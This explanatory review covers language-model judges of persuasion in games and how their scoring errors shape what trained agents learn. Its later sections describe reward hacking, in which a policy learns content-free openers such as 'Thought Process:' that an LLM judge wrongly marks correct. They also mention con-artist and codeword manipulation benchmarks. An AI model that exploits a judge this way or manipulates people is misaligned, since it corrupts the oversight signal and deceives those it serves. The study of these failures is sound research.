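# Language models as judges of persuasion in games, and how their errors shape what trained agents learn

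## How a language model scores persuasion in a game

In a persuasion game, one player tries to change what another believes or does, using only messages. In Werewolf, for example, a few players are secretly killers, everyone argues over who they are, and a vote removes one player. Researchers now have large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play these games, either to measure how persuasive a model is or to train it to persuade better. Both purposes require a score for how persuasive a message is, and in much of this work another language model assigns it.

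Errors in the score matter most when it is used to train an agent, because training pushes the agent toward whatever raises the score. If the scoring model rates an empty phrase highly, the agent may learn to use that phrase in every conversation. How easily this happens depends on what the scoring model reads and what it returns, and both vary a good deal between games.

### The parts of the game

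*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, separates three roles that a language model can fill. The *persuader* writes the messages. The *listener* is the player whose belief or choice the persuader tries to change. Many papers call the persuader the sender and the listener the receiver. The *judge* reads messages and returns a score or a verdict, and it may or may not be a player in the game. The *persuasion score* is the number the game assigns to a message or to a whole conversation.

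A small invented game will serve to compare the scoring designs. A traveller reaches a town gate after dark and may send the gatekeeper one message. The gatekeeper is a language model with instructions to open only to people who have a good reason to enter tonight. It reads the message, replies, and either opens the gate or leaves it shut. The traveller might send any of these:

- The letter: "The healer sent for this medicine tonight. Here is her letter, with her seal."
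- The plea: "I have walked since dawn and I am freezing. Please let me in."
- The flattery: "A gatekeeper as wise as you already knows that this gate should open."

Now suppose that the traveller is a model in training. Its *policy* is the probability distribution over everything it may say, and training shifts that distribution toward messages with high scores. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several messages for one prompt, the scorer gives each a reward r, and training reinforces the ones above the group's mean. The size of the push on message i is its *advantage*:

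A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the letter scores 4, the plea 3 and the flattery 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation 0.82, so the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then makes the letter more likely and the flattery less likely. If the scorer mistakenly gives the flattery a 5, the mean rises to 4 and the flattery's advantage becomes +1.22. The letter's advantage falls to 0, although its score hasn't changed.

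Training takes many such scores. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to speak persuasively in Werewolf on 4,000 speaking turns, with eight candidate utterances per turn and three passes through the data. This required about 96,000 scores for Werewolf alone. Human raters would have had to score 32 utterances a minute to keep pace with the roughly fifty hours of training.

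Plain evaluation faces a milder form of the same constraint, because studies with human participants are slow and costly, and ethics limits what they may test. The structured review *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026) argues for automation on these grounds. It presents what it describes as the first systematic taxonomy of the field, covering 30 fully automated methods from 27 papers. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), whose first author also led the review, summarises how those methods vary. The persuader may write a single text, converse with a simulated listener or argue in a debate among several agents. Its task ranges from honest advocacy on a social issue to convincing a listener of a false claim. The score may come from a model acting as judge, a model trained on human judgements, the listener's own report of its belief,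 a rule that checks the conversation for an event such as a payment, or the correct answers in a dataset.

Dataset answers matter little in games because there is rarely a correct thing to say. The remaining scoring methods fall into four designs, counting judges that see one message at a time separately from judges that see two.

### Rating a message on a rubric

A *rubric* is a written description of what each mark means. For the gate, it might assign 1 to an irrelevant message, 2 to a request without a reason, 3 to a reason without support, 4 to a reason with some support and 5 to a reason with conclusive proof. The judge takes the rubric, the situation and the message as input and returns a mark. It gives the letter 4, the plea 3 and the flattery 2. The mark records how the judge rates the message under that rubric. It doesn't depend on whether the message changed anyone's mind, or even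 whether the gatekeeper read it.

Some published methods score persuasion separately from its outcome. In one that Dementaviciute and colleagues re-ran, the persuader has up to ten turns to get a reluctant listener to agree to a harmless request, and a judge rates the effectiveness of the attempt from 1 to 5. The software records whether the listener agreed but does not use that decision to calculate the score. *Detecting Winning Arguments* (2026) instead scores each message on six persuasion strategies. For each strategy, a model writes a short analysis of the message and then gives a numerical score. Of two messages, the one with the higher average counts as more persuasive.

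In *Email in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the judge much more to read. In their game, HR Simulator, the player is a human-resources officer at a fictional company who must solve five awkward personnel problems by email. In one, a valued new engineer asks for a private office, which company rules reserve for managers of a certain grade, and the player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. A model answers the email in the recipient's character. In two of the scenarios, a model also writes what happens afterwards, because some mistakes surface only later. For example, an employee who has misread why he is unhappy may be pleased with an email that doesn't address the real cause. The judge then reads the scenario, the goal, the emails and any simulated outcome, and decides whether the player passes.

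When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the judge, people passed 23.5% of their attempts. The best models in the comparison, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed 48% and 54%. GPT-4o alone decided each pass, and models wrote most of each episode, so the figures compare how often people and models got a pass from GPT-4o.

Nguyen and colleagues also used rubrics to describe the emails. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each paragraph from 1 to 7 for tact, empathy and formality, and they averaged the ratings across paragraphs. In the private-office scenario, the ten emails that GPT-4o ranked highest had tact scores between 3.17 and 3.83. Emails by people averaged 3.04, and emails by Gemini averaged 4.79, above that range. A game that rewarded only tact would therefore have ranked these emails differently from GPT-4o, which judged whether they worked.

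### Comparing two messages

Marks on a scale are hard to keep steady, and a judge that gives almost everything a 4 tells a researcher little. A comparison does away with the scale. The judge reads two messages for the same situation and returns only its choice of the more persuasive one. Many such choices can then yield a ranking, usually through the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every message i a positive strength s(i) and assumes that

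P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose that a judge compares each pair of gate messages 30 times. It prefers the letter to the plea 20 times, the plea to the flattery 20 times, and the letter to the flattery 24 times. Strengths of 4 for the letter, 2 for the plea and 1 for the flattery reproduce these results exactly:

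- letter against plea: 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3, or 20 in 30
- plea against flattery: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3, or 20 in 30
- letter against flattery: 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5, or 24 in 30

Only the ratios between the strengths matter, since 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether any of the messages would open the gate. It also assumes that persuasiveness can be measured on a single scale. If the judge preferred the letter to the plea, the plea to the flattery and the flattery to the letter, each by 20 to 10, the best fit would give all three the same strength, and the result would not show those preferences.

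HR Simulator uses the Elo system from chess for the same purpose. The judge picks the email that better achieves the player's goal, and the predicted chance that email A beats email B is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R is an email's rating. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the strengths on a logarithmic scale: in the gate example the letter would stand about 120 points above the plea, and the plea 120 above the flattery. After each comparison the rating of A moves by K × (S(A) − E(A)), where S(A) is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Two emails that both start at 1500 have an even chance, so with K at 32 the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Because Elo ratings move one comparison at a time, they depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit to the whole set does not.

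A comparison measures the judge's preference, and the judge can be a person. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers made 9,702 comparisons of debate transcripts, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranked the 22 human and model debaters. The nine model configurations took the top nine places. They fell substantially when the debate's formal rules, rather than the crowd, determined who had won on logic.

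### Asking the listener what it believes

People usually call a message persuasive because it changed someone's mind. A belief-shift score roughly checks for that, which rubrics and comparisons don't do. A model plays the listener and rates its agreement with a claim before and after hearing the persuader. The *belief shift* is the second rating minus the first.

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, built an evaluation framework on this idea. The listener opens with a message and an agreement score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argues for the claim, regardless of its own view, sending one message in the short version and up to four in the long one. The conversation stops early if the listener reports a 5. The researchers fix the listener's opening message and score for each claim so that different persuaders face the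 same task. They used 961 disputed opinions on political, ethical and social matters, and separately tested false factual claims.

A listener who starts at 2 has more room to rise than one who starts at 4, so they divide the shift by the room available. With a as the score before and b as the score after, the normalised change is

(b − a) / (5 − a) if b is at least a, and (b − a) / (a − 1) if b is lower

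A listener that starts at 5 and stays there gets a score of zero. Suppose a gatekeeper starts at 2 on the claim "this traveller should come in tonight". If it reports 4 after the letter, the shift is +2 and the normalised change is 2/3, because the rating could have risen by at most 3. If it reports 1 after the flattery, the shift is −1 and the normalised change is −1, because the rating could not have fallen further. A one-point rise from 2 would have scored only 1/3. Normalising removes the advantage of facing a sceptical listener, but it also makes the effect of a single point depend on where the listener starts and which way it moves.

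*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic model of how much a sender can gain merely by choosing what information to reveal to a rational receiver, published by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011. In the gate example, 30 of every 100 night travellers are honest, and the gatekeeper opens only to someone who is at least 50% likely to be honest. It opens to nobody if it learns nothing about the travellers, and to 30 if it learns everything. Now suppose a guild hands out passes under a publicly known rule that gives one to every honest traveller and to 30 of the 70 dishonest ones. A traveller with a pass is honest with probability 30/60, which just meets the threshold, so the gate opens to 60 people. The guild has not lied about its rule, and the gatekeeper has reasoned correctly. The theory's only constraint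 is that the gatekeeper's beliefs must average out to its starting belief of 0.3, and they do, because its belief is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%.

The environments of Cheng and You carry this idea over to disputed claims from four collections of human argument, among them debates from debate.org and from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The listener chooses among discrete stances toward the claim, and the persuader's payoff grows as the stance moves in the desired direction. The score is the *persuasion gain*,

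gain = v(μ) − v(μ₀)

where μ₀ is the listener's belief before the message, μ its belief after, and v the persuader's expected payoff when the listener acts on that belief. In training, the gain becomes the reward, while the parameters of the listener model stay fixed. (The training formula in the paper sets the benchmark at the best payoff that any stance could bring. With a payoff that depends on the stance alone, no reward could then be positive, so the definition above is the one that fits the paper's own account of successful persuasion.) The same subtraction of beliefs supplies the reward in a courtroom game from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), where a model juror's final belief minus its starting belief makes up nearly the whole of it.

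The methods above rely on what the listener says. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, instead use the listener model's probabilities. After each turn in their environment, PersuArena, the software copies the conversation, puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener model in the copy, and then discards the copy. One question asks whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. The software scores each question as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", without having the model write an answer. A gatekeeper at 0.30 for yes and 0.60 for no scores −0.30. If the letter moves it to 0.55 and 0.35, it scores +0.20, a rise of 0.50. The reward for the turn is half the rise, averaged over the three questions. This measure is finer than a five-point scale and is available after every message, but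 it is still a change inside one particular model.

### Counting what happened in the game

A rule can also score the game from its final state, returning 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. This measures the effect on behaviour, which can differ from the effect on belief. Suppose the plea raises the gatekeeper's agreement from 2 to 4, as the letter did, but the gatekeeper keeps the gate shut because cold and tiredness are no special reason to enter tonight. The plea then gets the same score as the letter for belief shift, but 0 for the result.

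OpenAI uses two games of this type to test its models. In MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist and the listener holds 100 dollars; the score is the amount the listener hands over. In MakeMeSay, the persuader must get the listener to say a secret codeword without the listener noticing. Scoring this game also requires a judge to decide whether the listener has identified the word.

Game results are hard to use for training because they come late and reveal little about their causes. A Werewolf vote follows speeches by many players, and a victory follows several votes. Zhang and colleagues therefore reward each utterance for its effect on the next speaker. Their method is named after the Stackelberg game in economics, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's likely response into account.

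It works in steps. A large commercial model drafts an utterance for the current player, and lists three replies that the player would like to hear from the next speaker and three that would hurt. If Player 1 accuses Player 3, a good reply from Player 2 would back the accusation and promise a vote, and a bad one would turn suspicion on Player 1. A smaller model, the one in training, rewrites the draft in eight ways. A frozen model called the Measurer, which does not play, then estimates how probable each listed reply is after each rewrite. The reward for an utterance u is

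R(u) = Σ log P(desired reply after u) − Σ log P(undesired reply after u)

with each sum running over the three replies. To keep the arithmetic short, give the gate one reply of each kind: "Come in, I'll raise it" and "Nobody enters after dark". If their probabilities after the letter are 0.03 and 0.01, the reward is log 3, or 1.10. If they are 0.01 and 0.02 after the flattery, it is −0.69. GRPO turns the eight rewards into advantages as before.

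The Stackelberg Speaker is built for a game with winners and losers, but its training reward comes from a model listener's reaction, much as in PersuArena. It was then tested on game results. Over 500 matches of Werewolf with mixed line-ups, adding the trained rewriter raised the overall win rate of a basic agent from 35.0% to 39.7%, and that of the strongest existing agent from 38.6% to 44.7%. The players ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the Measurer, which gave the reward, was a Qwen model. The gain therefore carried over to other models, which the Measurer's scores alone could not have shown.

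Some games combine these scoring methods. In PersuArena, the listener's final decision is worth +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge's rubric mark, from 1 to 5, adds or subtracts up to 2 points. The probed changes in belief are also added, with a weight of 0.5.

### How far the designs agree

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published methods to a common setup and ran each on the same fifteen models, with a fixed listener and judge wherever a method needed them.

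| What the persuader must do | What produces the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Judge with a 1–5 rubric | Mean mark, rescaled to 0–1 |
| Justify one of two debate arguments | Judge compares the text with one by GPT-4, in both orders | Win rate |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | Scoring model that learned from human comparisons | Rating relative to the original |
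| Win support for a disputed opinion | Listener's stated agreement, before and after | −1 to 1 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Listener's questionnaire, before and after | −6 to +6 |
| Convince a listener of a false fact | Listener's answer to a question | Success rate |
| Defend a wrong answer in a three-agent debate | Shift in the other agents' answers | −1 to 1 |
| Con a listener out of money | Payment in the listener's reply | 0 to 100 dollars |
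| Make a listener say a codeword unnoticed | Word detection and a judge's ruling | Win rate |

Seven different models ranked first on at least one method. Among the eight methods that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between two methods was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Sampling noise does not explain such a low correlation, because each of the eight methods ranked the models similarly on both halves of its items.

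Methods with the same kind of scorer did not noticeably agree with each other. The task seemed to matter more. Five methods that called for honest argument agreed moderately (0.56 on average), while three that called for manipulation agreed neither with those five nor with one another. Eight methods are too few to settle this, and the grouping was not statistically significant after correction for the number of groupings tried.

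Part of the disagreement comes from refusals, which the study scores as zero, and has little to do with persuasive skill. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that ranked near the top on most of the honest tasks, refused every round of the codeword game. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34.

### A model's reaction in place of a person's

Rubric marks, comparisons and belief reports all depend on how a language model reads a message, but they are usually used to answer questions about people. A mark of 4 for the letter is evidence about persuasion only if people would also find the letter fairly convincing, and the gatekeeper's move from 2 to 4 is evidence only if a person at the gate would have moved in the same direction. If the goal is an agent that wins Werewolf against other models, the game's result measures success directly, without assuming that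 people would respond as the models do. But anyone who infers from an open gate that a human guard would have opened it is making that assumption.

Cheng and You offer some support for using a language model as the listener. They cite work in which language models approximate Bayesian inference, and they also ran a human study. In it, 45 participants assessed a total of 149 transcripts, each with three rounds between the persuader DeepSeek-R1 and the listener Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The participants evaluated the listener's decision after every round, and on the whole they found that its belief moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. The study did not test whether the participants would have changed their own minds on reading the same messages, since nobody was trying to persuade them.

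Bozdag and colleagues caution in their survey, however, that persuasion may not work on models as it does on people. Its effect also varies between models. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, GPT-4o resisted false claims over 50% more strongly than Llama-3.3-70B did, so a persuader's score depends on which model is listening. It also depends on which model is judging. When Nguyen and colleagues had several models rank the private-office emails, the weaker judges preferred emails reminding the engineer that he now earned more than in his last job. The stronger judges marked those emails down, and the researchers thought the reminder tactless.

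Rankings of persuaders stayed fairly similar when Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the models used to produce them. In two of their methods, they replaced the listener with a model from a different company, and the new rankings correlated with the old at 0.77 and 0.83. With a new judge, two rankings hardly changed and a third, from the 1–5 rubric, correlated with the original at 0.73. But models learn from much the same text, so their agreement could reflect shared habits as well as accuracy about people. Only some of the published methods have been checked against evidence from people. That evidence is strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for those that measure a change in belief or behaviour.

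## Checking a persuasion judge against human ratings

To check a judge, researchers have people rate a sample of the messages it rated, then compare its ratings with theirs, which are called the *human reference ratings*. The comparison can be hard to interpret because people disagree considerably about which messages are persuasive, and a judge can match their ratings most of the time without being able to tell strong messages from weak ones.

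### Running a validation study

To check whether a judge compares messages to the gatekeeper as people would, a researcher needs pairs of messages that include both easy and hard comparisons, in roughly the mix the judge will be given in use. Almost any judge will agree with people if every pair sets a sealed letter against an insult, and hardly any will if every pair contains two nearly identical pleas. If the messages argue for claims, some should argue for claims the judge is likely to label false, since judges tend to favour messages whose claims they would label true.

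In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, by Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked 5,000 arguments for a ban on single-use plastics through 50,000 pairwise comparisons. A language model had written the arguments. For a human study of this judge, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues picked 50 pairs of arguments, of which 17 had similar scores, 17 had a moderate gap and 16 had a large one.

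The sample should exclude any messages that the researcher used to tune the judge's instructions, because a judge can match human ratings on those messages but not on others. In one case, agreement fell from 80% on the tuning subset to 51.9% on the full set.

The researcher then collects several ratings for each pair, because one person's choice is a poor guide to what most people would choose. Suppose 65% of people prefer the letter to the plea. A single rater will pick the plea 35% of the time, a majority of three raters 28%, a majority of fifteen 11%, and a majority of 57 less than 1%. On pairs like this one, a judge that always picked the more popular message would still disagree with 28% of three-person majorities, entirely because of errors in the human reference.

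Bamberger and colleagues recruited 310 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Each person read ten pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one, under much the same instructions as the judge. Two further pairs tested attention by pairing a strong argument with a deliberately damaged one. The researchers dropped duplicate responses and anyone who failed either test, leaving 288 people and about 58 choices per pair.

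Every pair appeared in both orders, because position can affect a choice. Position affects model judges too. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) first asked models to pick the more persuasive of two Reddit messages. The models tended to pick the second one whatever it contained, so the researchers switched to scoring each message alone.

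Another remedy is to run each comparison twice. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, had a judge mark, from −3 to 3, how much more of some feature one text showed than another. They then swapped the texts, repeated the question and combined the two marks:

ε = ½ (ε_a − ε_b)

Suppose the first text deserves +1, but the judge adds a point to whichever text comes first. It returns +2 in the original order. After the swap it should return −1, but the extra point makes that 0. The combined mark is ½ (2 − 0) = 1, so the bias cancels out.

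The researcher first measures how much human raters agree with one another, because a judge can hardly be expected to match each person more often than people match each other. The right benchmark depends on what she compares the judge with. It is how often two raters agree if she compares the judge with single raters, or how often a single rater agrees with the majority if she compares it with the majority.

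### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Even a useless judge can score high on it. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of messages, where message A comes from a trained persuader and message B from its untrained version, and they prefer A in 80 pairs. A judge that always answers "A" agrees with people in 80% of pairs.

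*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. People choose A in 80% of the pairs and the judge always chooses A, so by chance they would agree on A in 0.8 × 1 of the pairs and on B in 0.2 × 0. That gives p_e = 0.8 and κ = (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

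A judge that chooses A in 80 pairs and B in 20, and matches people on 70 of the As and 10 of the Bs, also has 80% raw agreement. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. Unlike the answers of the judge that always says "A", this judge's choices carry some information about which messages people prefer.

On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as just as serious as one between 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* counts wide disagreements more heavily than narrow ones.

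Kappa compares two raters on items that both have rated. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, even if each has rated only some of the items:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how much ratings of the same item differ, and D_e is how much they would differ if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. If two people disagree on 44% of pairs and would disagree on 50% after shuffling, alpha is 1 − 0.44/0.50 = 0.12.

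*Rank correlation* ignores the marks themselves and compares only the order in which two raters place the items. One version, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose people rate the letter 5, the plea 4 and the flattery 3, while a judge rates them 3, 2 and 1. Tau is 1 because the order is the same, even though every rating differs. If the judge swapped its ratings for the plea and the flattery, two pairs would be in the same order as in the human ratings and one in the opposite order, so tau would fall to 1/3.

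### How well judges match people's ratings

In the study of plastics arguments, two participants who read the same pair of arguments chose the same one 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.118. GPT-5-mini chose the argument that most participants chose in 72.0% of pairs.

The 56% and 72% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the judge outperforms people. The 56% is agreement between one person and another, while the 72% is the judge's agreement with the majority of dozens of people, which is a much steadier reference. On average, 65.2% of participants were in the majority, so a fairer benchmark for the judge is a typical participant, who sided with the majority about 65% of the time. The judge's 72% is 36 of 50 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to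 83%. The judge did about as well as a typical participant on this topic, and the sample is too small to show that it did better.

Bamberger and colleagues put more weight on another figure. They removed one participant at a time and checked whether the judge or that participant agreed better with the rest. The judge did at least as well as the participant in 84.1% of comparisons. But this measure counts ties as successes for the judge, and with only two options, a tie occurs whenever the judge and the participant choose the same argument. A judge that chose at random would tie half the time and win about 17% of the time, when the participant was in the minority and the random judge chose with the majority. It would score about 67% in total, so the margin over guessing is smaller than 84.1% suggests.

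The gap between the judge's scores for two arguments was also a poor predictor of how clearly people saw a difference between them. Participants agreed with one another on 58.4% of choices when the scores were close, 51.5% when the gap was moderate, and 58.3% when the scores were far apart.

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models as judges of much longer and more varied texts. They used 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each, which IBM researchers had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a system for debating against people. Expert human debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and automated systems had produced the other 479, some by generating text and some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen crowd workers had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.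 The models answered the same question.

To compare model judges with people, the researchers took pairs of crowd workers who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one worker with a model, and calculated weighted kappa between the model and the remaining worker. Some models agreed with a worker as closely as workers agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, agreed more closely. Because each pair of workers shared few speeches, the researchers also compared each judge's ranking of all 631 speeches with the ranking by average human rating, using tau-c, a form of Kendall's tau for scales with different numbers of values.

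The judges ranked differently on the two measures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a higher kappa than the larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. Sternlicht and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the marks. Kappa tends to be higher when a judge uses each mark about as often as people do, while tau depends only on how the judge orders the speeches. The stronger judges tended to order the speeches much as people did but gave them lower marks.

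The effect on training depends on whether the low marks are uniform. If a judge took one point off every message, the advantages in GRPO wouldn't change, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But the judges in this study were harsher on some speeches than others. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, as human raters did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' average. If one training group contained both kinds of speech, this judge would favour the human experts' style by more than human raters would.

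### Rated persuasiveness and actual persuasion

Participants in these two studies chose the argument that seemed more persuasive, or marked a speech as a good opening, and neither task required them to change their minds. Bamberger and colleagues note that their study measured people's preferences among arguments, not the arguments' effect on readers. Pauli and colleagues likewise define persuasive language as a style of writing meant to influence, whether or not it succeeds. A judge can therefore match people's ratings closely and still predict poorly what changes their beliefs or behaviour.

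*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus et al., Anthropic, 2024) measured how far written arguments shifted people's support for a claim, on a scale from 1 to 7. Cheng and You report that scores from models did not correlate well with the human results. That finding is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from models of that period, but the human data remain useful for showing how hard the task is.

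Only about three people read each of Anthropic's 1,313 arguments. Among pairs of readers who started from the same rating and read the same argument, 52% reported the same change. A judge that ignored the argument and always guessed "no change" would have matched a reader's response 65% of the time, more often than another reader did. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If 65% of readers report no change, two unrelated readers will agree at least 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so kappa between readers can be at most about 0.17. When people's responses are this inconsistent, a low correlation between a judge and those responses is weak evidence that the judge is bad.

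Labruna and colleagues tested persuasion judges on changes of mind that people had declared outside any experiment. On Reddit's ChangeMyView, someone who posts an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changes it. Each of the 807 test pairs contained a reply that had earned a delta and a similar one from the same discussion that had not. Models that scored each reply without seeing the original post picked the reply with the delta 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With the post, they reached 59% to 62%. The best result, 64.5%, came from a small network that the researchers trained on a model's scores for six persuasion strategies. Even an excellent judge of what persuades people in general would miss many of these pairs, because each depends on a single person's reaction.

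The same method can predict behaviour. In a dataset of conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, the trained network's typical error in predicting the donation was 4.63, compared with 102 and 152 for models that the researchers simply asked for a prediction. Most of that gain may have little to do with persuasion, because the network was trained on real donations. A predictor that had learned only the usual amount would also avoid very large errors.

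*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured both ratings and real donations. Participants held a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with one of 18 professional fundraisers. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The study involved 2,888 people, and the gap between Claude and the fundraisers was far too large to be due to chance.

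The participants also rated their partner on 14 statements about seven persuasive techniques, and they rated the model higher on all 14. The ratings therefore matched which persuader had raised more money, but they were less informative about how. The researchers had instructed the model to use just one technique, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The ratings differed most on two others, helping people plan how to act and building up from small commitments to larger ones. The researchers caution that the uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. So a judge that reproduced these ratings exactly could still be wrong about which features of a message raise donations.

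Ratings were even less informative about truthfulness. In the same project's experiments on political attitudes, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If a game used a judge to penalise deception, the judge's agreement with ordinary readers' impressions would not be evidence that it could detect false claims.

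Attitude change is also an unreliable substitute for behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI models made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. People who felt they had learned a lot tended to change their attitudes more, but they were not noticeably more likely to act. If a game's goal is to get people to act, checking judges against attitude change may lead to choosing the wrong one.

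The timing of the measurement also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations with AI models. The models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A judge that predicts what people believe just after a conversation may therefore be of little use for predicting what they will believe the next year.

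### Why agreement does not certify a reward

A judge may be unsafe to train against even if it agrees with people and their ratings match the messages' actual effects. These checks used ordinary messages, and training changes which messages the judge sees.

Agreement is an average over a sample. If messages fall into types, then

agreement = Σ (share of messages of type t) × (agreement on type t)

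Training changes how common each kind of message is, but it doesn't change the judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 900 of 1,000 ordinary messages. Two of the 1,000 contain an empty phrase, such as "as any wise gatekeeper knows", which the judge rates highly and people do not. Because these are only 2 of the 100 disagreements, fixing this error would raise agreement from 90% to 90.2%, a change that no validation study of normal size could detect.

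Now a persuader trains against this judge until the phrase appears in 95% of its messages. The judge is wrong about all of those and agrees with people on about nine in ten of the rest, so overall agreement drops from 90% to about 4.5%. The judge would still give each of the original 1,000 messages the same score as before.

Kappa, alpha and rank correlation don't solve this problem, because they also summarise the sample. A larger sample helps only a little. When 2 messages in 1,000 contain the phrase, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of including none of them. Even if one were included, it would look like any other disagreement between a judge and its raters.

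A milder version of this problem affects studies that involve no training. Sternlicht and colleagues validated their judges on speeches that predate modern language models, and the newest system that produced any of them was GPT-2. The strongest judges then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, above those of expert debaters. That ranking may well be right, but GPT-4.1 writes very differently from the systems in the validation set, so the judges' agreement with human ratings on the old speeches supports it only indirectly.

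Bamberger and colleagues also searched for arguments that their judge, GPT-5-mini, would score highly. They fitted a statistical model to predict its scores from the sequence of topics and rhetorical moves in an argument, then used the model to choose 50 untried sequences from a possible million. GPT-5-mini preferred the resulting arguments to ones from random sequences in 78.7% of comparisons. The researchers matched the arguments for length, which alone could account for 48% of the variation in the judge's scores. But the 288 human participants had read only arguments from the original pool, so their 72% agreement with the judge does not establish that people would also prefer the new ones. People would have to rate those too. A persuader's messages may likewise need fresh human ratings several times during training, as they drift away from those in the original check.

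## What persuasion judges reward by mistake

A judge model can give a high score to an empty message, to a poor message with a persuasive phrase added, or to an unsupported claim that the model would itself label true. Most of the evidence on empty messages and added phrases comes from mathematics, where researchers can be certain that an answer deserved no credit. They can't be that certain about persuasion, where even deciding what counts as a judge's mistake takes care.

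### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that went wrong. The policy, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions with known answers, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B judged its responses. The judge received the question, the response and the correct answer, then returned YES (a reward of 1) if the response matched the correct answer and NO (a reward of 0) if it didn't. The training method was REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO that also makes rewarded responses more likely.

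During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy moved sharply away from its starting distribution. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94.3% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. Nearly all the other replies were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

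The same judge did well on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.88 against human verdicts. To find out how common the failure was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten strings that contain no answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers, including "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. Because none of the strings answers a question, every YES is an error, and the false-positive rate is the share of questions on which a judge outputs YES.

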